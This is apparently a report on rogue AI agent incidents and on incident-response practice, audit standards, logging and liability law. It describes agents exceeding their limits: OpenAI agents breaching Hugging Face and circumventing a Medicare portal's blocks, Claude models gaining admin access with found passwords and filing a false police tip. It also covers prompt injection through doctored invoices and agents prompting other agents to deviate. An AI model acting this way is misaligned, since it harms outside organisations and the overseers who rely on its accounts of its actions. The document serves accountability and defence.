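The notice reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it the next afternoon during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September. The public learned of it on 24 September.

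Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public inbox. But the agency had set up that inbox for reports of security flaws, and the government was responsible for the nine days between the email's arrival and the call to his office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

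At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He said it had since learned that partial information is better than silence. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

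An early notice can be incomplete and still be useful. In September the government named three other public bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents might have visited, and by the hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government websites. But Services Australia needed only the portal's name and a description of the flaw to take its portal offline.

The affected party may also want the breach kept quiet for a while. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A company that tells a system's owner immediately can therefore still have good reason to wait before telling everyone else.

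### Other agents that reached outsiders

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's machine in January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model used a password it found to gain administrator access and viewed one person's personal information. In all four cases Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic did not discover the January case until August and that it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts to find the incidents.

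In another case, which involved no break-in, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to the police tip form, where it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator followed it up.

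The false tip was dated 18 July. Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, which confirms the widely quoted delay of 72 days, but only as the time to discovery. The police say they heard from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's report, gives the date as 8 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that company representatives met police officials on 8 October, which may explain the difference.

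| | Agent acted | Developer found out | Affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 13 July from its own systems; 20 July who was responsible |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

(The Medicare dates are in Australian time.)

Anthropic's report of 9 October covered other unwanted actions on government websites. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It says it spends over $500,000 a day on computing to search for others, so more will probably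 come to light.

### What the American practices ask for

NIST issued the ten practices on 16 October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices fall into five stages, which The National Law Review describes in detail.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Give agents least-privilege access and a strict list of permitted network addresses; hold drills; have leaders accept the risk before a run starts |
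| Detect | 3–4 | Monitor the model, its software, the machine and the network; keep agents away from the monitors |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve logs and model versions; stop the affected agents and pause similar ones; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from trusted copies and check every control before restarting |
| Report | 8–10 | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

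A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, explicit or implicit, define the agent's task or keep people in charge of it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. A control incident originates with the AI system, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which someone attacks a system. One event can be both, as when a laboratory's control incident was also a break-in at Hugging Face.

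"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act, so the agencies treat prompt injection as an instruction. If hidden text in an invoice leads Ruth's expense agent to claim €2,000 for a stranger, the company has a security incident but not a control incident. The distinction has some use because stopping an attacker requires different fixes from correcting an agent that departs from its task on its own, though it matters less to whoever loses the money.

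The definition is harder to apply when agents influence each other. OpenAI found that messages from some agents had caused others to deviate from their task. If such a message counts as an instruction from an adversary, the agent that obeyed it did nothing "uninstructed". The agent that wrote the message still acted uninstructed, so the Hugging Face breach would be a control incident either way. But investigators would have to sort hundreds of actions by which agent had prompted which.

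### Testing the practices on the two breaches

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts before the Hugging Face breach, so more monitoring alone might not have prevented it. The weaker point was the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. Under the sixth practice, operators would instead stop affected runs automatically and pause similar agents.

The seventh practice would have made the restart harder. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC that night. The rebuilt server blocked some early attempts, but the agents then found a flaw unknown to OpenAI. Replaying the earlier incident against the repaired controls, one of the suggested checks, would have shown that the old route was closed but could have falsely reassured OpenAI about new ones. The stricter network boundary recommended by the first practice was the better protection.

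Reporting could have helped even earlier. On 26 May, agents in a separate experiment used the exposed credentials of six Hugging Face users and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July breach. But if OpenAI had traced the activity at the time and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had about six weeks' warning that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' logins. The eighth practice covers every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even those that were not its final target, so it would also cover the other company where the agents stored files.

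The practices apply less well to the Medicare breach. A strict list of permitted addresses works for an agent that needs a few software packages, but an agent researching Australian health spending needs the open web, and a sensible list of sources would have included the Medicare statistics portal. Preventing the breach would have required a monitor that detected what the agent was sending to the portal, or a model that accepted the portal's refusals.

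It is unclear whether the case counts as a control incident. The agent got around blocks that belonged to Services Australia, not to its operator, so OpenAI's own limit on the task was at most implicit. The action must also be "significant", and both governments and companies have called the effects minor. In each case, the laboratory makes the first judgement about its own agent. If it decides that an event does not qualify, the affected party may never hear of it.

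The practices clearly favour telling the affected party, but The National Law Review's detailed summary mentions no deadline in days, so OpenAI's 29 days of checking would not obviously have breached them.

### The view from the receiving end

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, objects that the document serves laboratories and leaves out the organisations their agents enter. It counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The article also criticises the document's list of layers to monitor (model, software, machine and network) for omitting identity systems and access tokens. A deployed agent acts through these, and the resulting logs are usually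 outside its control.

This objection is sound for agents that log in. Records of credential use could have helped Hugging Face notice odd activity under valid logins, and a deployer of an agent like Ruth's would want the same records. They would not have helped Services Australia, because the agent never logged in and the useful evidence was the portal's own record of requests.

The article is most persuasive on how long to keep such records. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. Under that policy, the portal's records of the breach would have disappeared around 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email. Services Australia's staff were still checking logs on 18 September to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI said. Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading companies to worry about these matters, but the dates support its advice.

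In the agencies' defence, they wrote the practices for a different audience. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, describes it as organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Both OpenAI breaches involved such agents. Starting with the laboratories is reasonable, since they can prevent an incident and Services Australia could only have limited it. The practices also address identity. They include least privilege and the revocation of credentials, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer to a separate NIST report on protecting identity tokens. However, their list of things to monitor does not include token logs.

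NIST also plans to revise its general advice on incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The revision would cover autonomous agents and may include a separate part on harm from unintended actions. NIST also intends to examine what AI systems should log. Until those documents appear, an organisation whose systems an outside agent has entered has to rely on general security advice.

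### Who has to notify whom

Data breach laws mostly place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. They are designed for breaches by criminals, who are not expected to report themselves. An AI company that discovers its own agent was the intruder does not fit that pattern, and the closest rules were written for other relationships or require a report to a government office.

| Rule | Who must notify | Who must hear | Time |
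|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation that held personal information | The regulator and the people affected | 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation responsible for personal data | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the regulator; without undue delay for the people |
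| The same regulation | A supplier that processes the data for that organisation | The organisation | Without undue delay |
| California's frontier AI law | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |

The Australian duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia, and only if the agent had reached personal information. A briefing to the responsible minister said the breach had no regulatory implications. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an official audit's finding that, between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time.

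The European rule for suppliers comes closest to covering what happened, because it requires one company to tell another about a breach. But it applies only when the first already handles data for the second, and OpenAI was not processing anything for Services Australia. California's law applies to developers, but most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so neither breach clearly qualifies. Even if one did, a report to the state would not have reached the Australian government.

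On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on the false police tip, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* mentions no statute or deadline for the requirement, so it is unclear how binding it is.

Contracts can require faster notice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop asked for stronger contract terms on incident notices. A company that buys an agent can insist on such terms, but Services Australia and the Philadelphia police had made no such purchase and so had no contract to add them to.

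Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October hearing that they would welcome it. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would already tell Australian authorities about a misbehaving agent "within a matter of days, or sooner". When he said this, Anthropic had known about the false tip for about a week and had not yet told the Philadelphia police.

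The effect of such a law would depend on when the deadline starts to run. Under a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to email Services Australia by 15 August, rather than on 10 September. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. A deadline that runs only from discovery also gives a company less reason to search its old records, so a reporting law would probably need to require monitoring as well.

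## ISO/IEC 42001 and the new audit laws: what an outside auditor can check

OpenAI and Anthropic found several of their agents' intrusions by searching their own records, so the owners of the affected systems had to rely largely on what the companies told them. An independent auditor could check what these companies, or ordinary businesses that run agents, report about their agents' actions. Most audits available today examine how an organisation manages AI, and few test what a particular agent does with its credentials. The first American law to require outside audits applies only to the largest model developers, from 2028.

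### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It has the same structure as the older ISO standards for quality and information security. The organisation sets a policy for AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and the effects on people, chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects those that don't. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation must state in writing which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

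A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, since ISO does not issue certificates itself. The body's auditors read the company's documents, interview its staff and look at a sample of its records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check every year.

Suppose Ruth's employer wants a certificate that covers its internal use of AI. The auditor could ask for the risk assessment of expense-agent-4, the name of the manager responsible for it and the notes of the last review. One control in the annex concerns event logs, so the auditor could also ask for proof that the company keeps them while the agent is in use. But the auditor would not normally send the agent a doctored invoice to test it. If the company had considered prompt injection, decided to accept the risk and recorded the decision, it might well pass the audit even though such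 an invoice could still make the agent claim €2,000 for a stranger.

A management audit can find problems that a test of one agent would miss, such as an agent that nobody is responsible for or one that is still running after its project has ended. But the resulting certificate does not prove that an agent is safe. It also covers only a stated scope, so a supplier may have certified its work on one product while selling another. Most products in the AI Agent Index document some compliance standard, but for these reasons that is little evidence of how the agents behave.

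### SOC 2, AIUC-1 and who earns from them

Business customers in the United States more often ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against them. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

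SOC 2 predates today's agents, but parts of it apply to them. An accountant who checks that a company closes the accounts of departing employees can check agent accounts too, if the company has listed them. The criteria do not cover whether a model obeys hidden text in an invoice.

AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with advice from outside experts. Certification includes technical tests of the agent itself, such as whether it makes unsafe tool calls and whether it resists hostile prompts. These tests must be repeated while the certificate is valid.

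| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | ISO and IEC, through national standards bodies | The American accountants' institute | AIUC, a private company |
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | A company's controls over systems and data | An agent and the controls around it |
| Result | A certificate | An accountant's report | A certificate |
| Who earns from it | Standards bodies that sell the text; certification bodies | Accounting firms | AIUC, which also sells insurance for agents; its auditors |

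The company under audit pays the auditor in all three schemes, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. AIUC's incentives are more mixed, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if its tests are too easy. That is a good reason to trust the tests, but AIUC also gains when more companies get certified and buy policies, and it controls the text of the standard. Published figures comparing losses from certified and uncertified agents would be better evidence of whether the tests are reliable than these incentives are.

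### What a usable record contains

An auditor who wants to examine an agent's conduct needs a record of it. A useful entry has at least five parts, shown here for Ruth's expense report:

| Part | Entry | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | expense-agent-4, configuration 12 | Which agent acted, and in which version |
| Principal | Ruth | For whom it acted |
| Authority | Grant G-17: submit reports up to €500, until 18:00 | Within what limits |
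| Tool call | Submit report 881, €412 | What it tried to do |
| Result | Accepted at 09:04 | What happened |

The configuration number matters because an agent can change while its name stays the same. Developers often describe a model in a model card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card provides no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. The record should also include refused calls, because an owner would want to know that an agent had tried to approve its own report five times, even if the refusals prevented any damage.

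Recording everything the agent read and wrote is harder. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make logs bulky and repetitive, and useful signals hard to find. The five parts above take up little space, so the company could keep them for years, along with a hash of each document the agent read, and keep the documents for a shorter time. An investigator who later obtained a copy of the invoice could use the hash to check that it was the file the agent read.

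### Three entries in a chain

Hashes can also show whether anyone has altered the log. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the system then calculates a hash of the whole new entry. Here are three entries from the company's expense system, with short invented hashes in place of the real ones, which typically have 64 characters:

```
1  previous: 0000
   expense-agent-4 for Ruth, G-17: attach receipt to 881: accepted
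   hash: 7c1e

2  previous: 7c1e
   expense-agent-4 for Ruth, G-17: submit 881, EUR 412: accepted
   hash: b92a

3  previous: b92a
   expense-agent-4 for Ruth, G-17: approve 881: refused
   hash: 40d7
```

Suppose someone later changes €412 to €612 in the second entry. When recalculating that entry's hash, the auditor gets e35f instead of the b92a stored in the third entry, and so knows that someone changed either the second entry or the stored hash.

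A more careful cheat would recalculate the second hash, put it into the third entry and recalculate the third hash as well. The chain would then be consistent again, but its last hash would no longer be 40d7. The company therefore has to give the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control, for example by sending it to the auditor every hour. Without that copy, a cheat could also delete the third entry and hide the refused approval, since no later entry refers to it.

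A chain with an outside copy gives the company the tamper-evident record that NIST's tenets call for. It cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded or correct an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

### Whose log to believe

It therefore matters who writes the log. If Ruth asks her agent what it did, it may reply that it submitted a report for €412. The model generated that reply, and it may be mistaken or still influenced by the doctored invoice. The expense system records the request it received and its own response, and the agent cannot change that record unless someone has given it access. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and using several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system logs.

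However, the expense system records only what it receives. Its log can prove that the agent claimed €2,412, but not that white text on a hotel invoice led it to do so. To find that out, the auditor also needs the log that the software around the model keeps of which documents the agent opened. The auditor can match the two logs by a request number that appears in both.

The owner of the receiving system may have a stake in what its logs show. When a customer and a shop disagree about an order, the shop controls the log and stands to lose the money. AP2's signed receipts help because both sides keep a copy that neither can alter unnoticed. After the Medicare breach, by contrast, Services Australia had reason to uncover everything OpenAI's agent had done, and it used its own logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported.

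### A procurement agent with clean logs

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide that six agencies published on 1 May 2026, describes a case in which good records of the usual kind would not have helped. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, noted in its announcement that organisations increasingly build agents into mission-critical environments.

In the guide's example, an organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent and stop checking its actions. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and, with carefully worded requests, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments that no ordinary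 user could approve. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal.

Suppose one of those entries records that procurement-agent approved payment 5520, for €48,000, and that the payment system accepted it. The entry is accurate and unaltered, so the chain of hashes is intact. The agent is the right one and its credential is valid. But the entry lacks a principal and a specific authority. If the system had been required to record which employee asked for the payment and which order it belonged to, it would have had to leave both fields blank, and it could have refused the payment. The record of the tool's output would then show the investigator where the instruction came from.

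The Australian Signals Directorate recommends measures that would supply the missing information. Agents should be able to delegate only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. A central policy system should check every request as it arrives, and the logs should show which tools an agent used and what it retrieved. Organisations should also write down who is legally accountable for their agents and who owns the risk.

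The guide contains no figures on how well these measures work, and it describes itself as general material, not legal advice. Its most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the procurement agent because it approves payments. Many companies already use agents for riskier tasks, and the guide's detailed advice about high-impact actions suggests that it was written with such uses in mind.

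### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government takes a more permissive approach. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that compliance with the country's framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, including those that buy them from someone else. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies, and the current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

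Much of its advice on records agrees with the joint guide. Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The record should show in which capacity the agent acted, since the same agent may sometimes work independently and sometimes for a particular employee. People should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves, and nobody should be able to delete the records of an agent's failures.

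The main difference is in what agents may do. The joint guide generally limits them to low-risk tasks, while IMDA asks each organisation to weigh the possible harm, how likely it is and whether it can be undone. One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, an automation company whose agent receives all the company's internal IT requests. The agent handles 60% of them without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't act on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

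Dayos puts password resets in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible, which seems too optimistic. The company can reset a password again, but if the agent gave the first new password to an impostor, the impostor may have copied the victim's files long before the next review. The company's description of the scheme includes no error rates. An auditor who only checked that Dayos follows its own tiers would not notice that password resets may be in the wrong tier.

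Some of the framework's other examples come closer to a real test of an agent's access. Knovel Engineering, an outside consultancy, examined an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited. Its testers logged in to seven accounts with limited rights, across four subject areas, and asked roundabout questions about other parts of the business. A user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. Any company could commission a test like this, which would show far more about confused deputies than a policy document does.

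In a trial by Google and several Singapore agencies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. The testers had recorded its reasoning at each step, and this sometimes included the assumption that the agent had to pass on all the information it had. The record gave the testers a specific fault to correct, although recorded reasoning doesn't prove why a model did something.

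### Who must be audited, and from when

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits don't start until 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to make disclosures to the state and protect whistleblowers apply from 2027.

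The audit duty covers what the law calls large frontier developers. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) gives the threshold as $500 million. This refers to annual revenue, as in the Californian law that served as a model. Such a developer must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also regulates the auditor's access and the storage and publication of the results.

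The framework must cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were running in an internal test. So an auditor could ask whether a developer followed its own rules before restarting a test like that one. But the law is about catastrophic harm, so an audit might not cover an intrusion as minor as the one at Medicare. The law also doesn't apply to Ruth's employer or the furniture shop that uses HubSpot's Breeze, however much access they give their agents.

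California and New York also have laws on large developers, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the Illinois law's annual independent audit as the notable difference from those two. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

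Two California bills from 2025 deal with auditors more directly. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have set rules on their conduct and independence. Neither original text required a company that merely uses an agent to have it audited. Legislators have since amended both bills, so the original texts illustrate the ideas but don't establish anyone's current duties.

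The EU's AI Act applies to organisations that deploy AI systems, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The provider of a high-risk system must build it to record events automatically and to allow human oversight. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the system works, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them.

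| Rule | Outside audit | Does it reach an agent's deployer? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | No, only large model developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Voluntary certification | No duty | A bill from 2025 |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Rules for auditors, not a duty to hire one | No duty | A bill from 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Usually none; most providers assess themselves | Yes, for logs and oversight | 2 December 2027 |
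| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products such as machinery | Often, under existing product rules | Yes, for logs and oversight | 2 August 2028 |

Ruth's expense agent probably falls outside the European duties, since filing one's own expenses is not on the list of high-risk uses, though an agent that ranked her for promotion would be covered. The six-month rule is sensible for both. Following it would also have preserved the Medicare portal's records well past the date of OpenAI's email.

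The law requires an outside check of companies that build the most powerful models, and it requires some companies that use agents to keep logs. Thousands of other businesses have agents that handle money and records, but no legal duty to let anyone examine them. Any outside check of those agents depends on contracts and voluntary schemes.

### A profile for one agent in one place

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, the working draft from September 2026, proposes such a scheme for banks and insurers. The scheme would give them a common form for stating, testing and comparing claims about their agents, while leaving the choice of controls to each institution and its regulators. Each profile covers one agent as one company has set it up, including its model, tools and credentials. The company makes a claim about the agent that a test can disprove. The claim states how independently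 the agent works, in what setting, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and what controls apply to it.

For expense-agent-4, the claim could be that it reliably files employees' travel expenses, with a person approving each submission. It may read receipts and submit reports, but it may not approve reports, move money or create other agents. It has its own credential and a €500 limit, and it cannot write to the log.

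The part about human approval is unusually strict. If the log shows that Ruth approves everything within a second and never changes or rejects anything, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, regardless of the company's settings. The draft also suggests adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Ruth might see a claim for a hotel in a city she never visited. This would give the company figures on approval fatigue, which NIST and OpenClaw's maintainers could only describe without measuring.

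The draft defines three levels of evidence. At the first, the company compiles a profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the second, the company tests the agent in its own environment. At the third, a qualified outside assessor runs those tests and signs the result. A separate label covers agents tested in a shared environment with hidden tasks, which would let a bank compare its agent with another bank's. According to the draft, this last part needs more technical work.

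Three of the six authors have ties to MLCommons, an industry body known for its AI benchmarks, which would be an obvious host for the shared tests. One of them, Mike Hsu, formerly headed the US agency that supervises national banks, so the proposal reflects some knowledge of what supervisors look for.

The profile does not judge whether an agent's cybersecurity is adequate, and its ranking of actions ignores data theft through security flaws. These omissions matter for an agent with credentials, which could earn an independently signed profile for filing expenses correctly and still be easy to fool with a doctored invoice. A buyer would need an adversarial test as well.

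### When a test result expires

Suppose an assessor tests expense-agent-4 in March and the supplier replaces the model in April. The March result describes an agent that no longer exists. The same can happen when the company adds a tool, grants a new permission or changes the instructions. Anyone who relies on a signed profile in June needs to know whether it still applies.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* accepts this objection and gives every profile an end date and a list of changes that void it. These include allowing the agent to take a more consequential kind of action, removing a critical control, and switching to a new model that could alter the behaviour tested. Other changes require only a partial retest. Many banks build their agents on a shared internal platform, and a material change to the platform would void the profile of every agent on it. This makes sense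 because a faulty permission template would affect them all, but one update could leave a bank with thousands of agents to reassess. The draft also mentions a stricter option, under which a profile lapses after a set number of days unless the company renews it.

A list of changes works only if the company notices them. When the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may alter it without changing its name, so the company needs a contract that fixes the version or requires notice of changes. It is also difficult to decide which changes matter. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined prompts, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. But it warns that small changes can have large effects in complex systems, and adding a single line to an agent's instructions may be such a change.

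Even a current test result can only limit how high the failure rate might be. If an agent passes 300 realistic test cases without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level (3 divided by the number of cases approximates this limit well). At that rate, an agent that files 2,000 reports a month would get about 20 of them wrong. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the real work resembles the tests, but an attacker who doctors an invoice will try to make it different from the test cases.

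Cost will probably determine how current the evidence is. A company can rerun an automated set of 300 cases overnight whenever the model changes, but it is unlikely to bring back an outside assessor each time. As a practical compromise, the assessor could approve the tests and check a sample of the runs, while the company reruns the tests after every change and adds each result to a tamper-evident log.

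## From Air Canada to the EU Product Liability Directive: who is liable for what an agent does

A good log can show what an agent did and for whom, but courts have little experience deciding who must pay for damage the agent causes. The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that gave an Air Canada customer wrong information about a discount.

### A chatbot's mistake about a fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. An employee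 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attributes the words "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but they are Rivers's description of its argument.

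Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and lose by. He found that Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care and had not taken enough to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but it never produced them. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. His own figures put the damages at $670.88, so Moffatt received $20 too little because of arithmetic errors.

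The decision does not bind any other court, even in British Columbia, where the tribunal handles small claims. Business Law Today notes that it is "not a court decision". In an email to colleagues, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) found the analysis rather superficial. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not address whether the law should treat scripted programs and language models differently. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, sees the ruling as a small step beyond earlier cases on pre-programmed tools.

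### Cases about software that acts

Courts have decided fewer cases about software that took an action. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains the theory that Workday itself, not its software, was the employers' "agent". A vendor may therefore be liable when its customers hand it a decision. But the ruling only let the claim proceed, and it concerned employment law.

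The breaches by OpenAI's agents have led to several lawsuits. A non-profit group sued under California's computer access law, and Florida's attorney general sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California also sued on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards and monitoring. None of these cases has reached a final judgment. They may clarify what a developer must do while testing its models, but are less likely to settle who is liable when a business's agent makes a bad purchase.

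### Contracts that no person has read

American contract law has had rules for purchases by software since about 2000. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, according to the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Minnesota's enacted version, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*). It also covers a person who deals with an electronic agent, such as a shopper at an online checkout.

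The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. It defines an electronic agent as an automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one, without a person's review at the time. An AI agent easily fits that definition. A court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

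UETA helps somewhat with attribution. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and a party can prove this in any way, such as by showing that a security procedure worked. The drafters saw an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and left it to courts to adapt the law.

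### Why agency law does not quite fit

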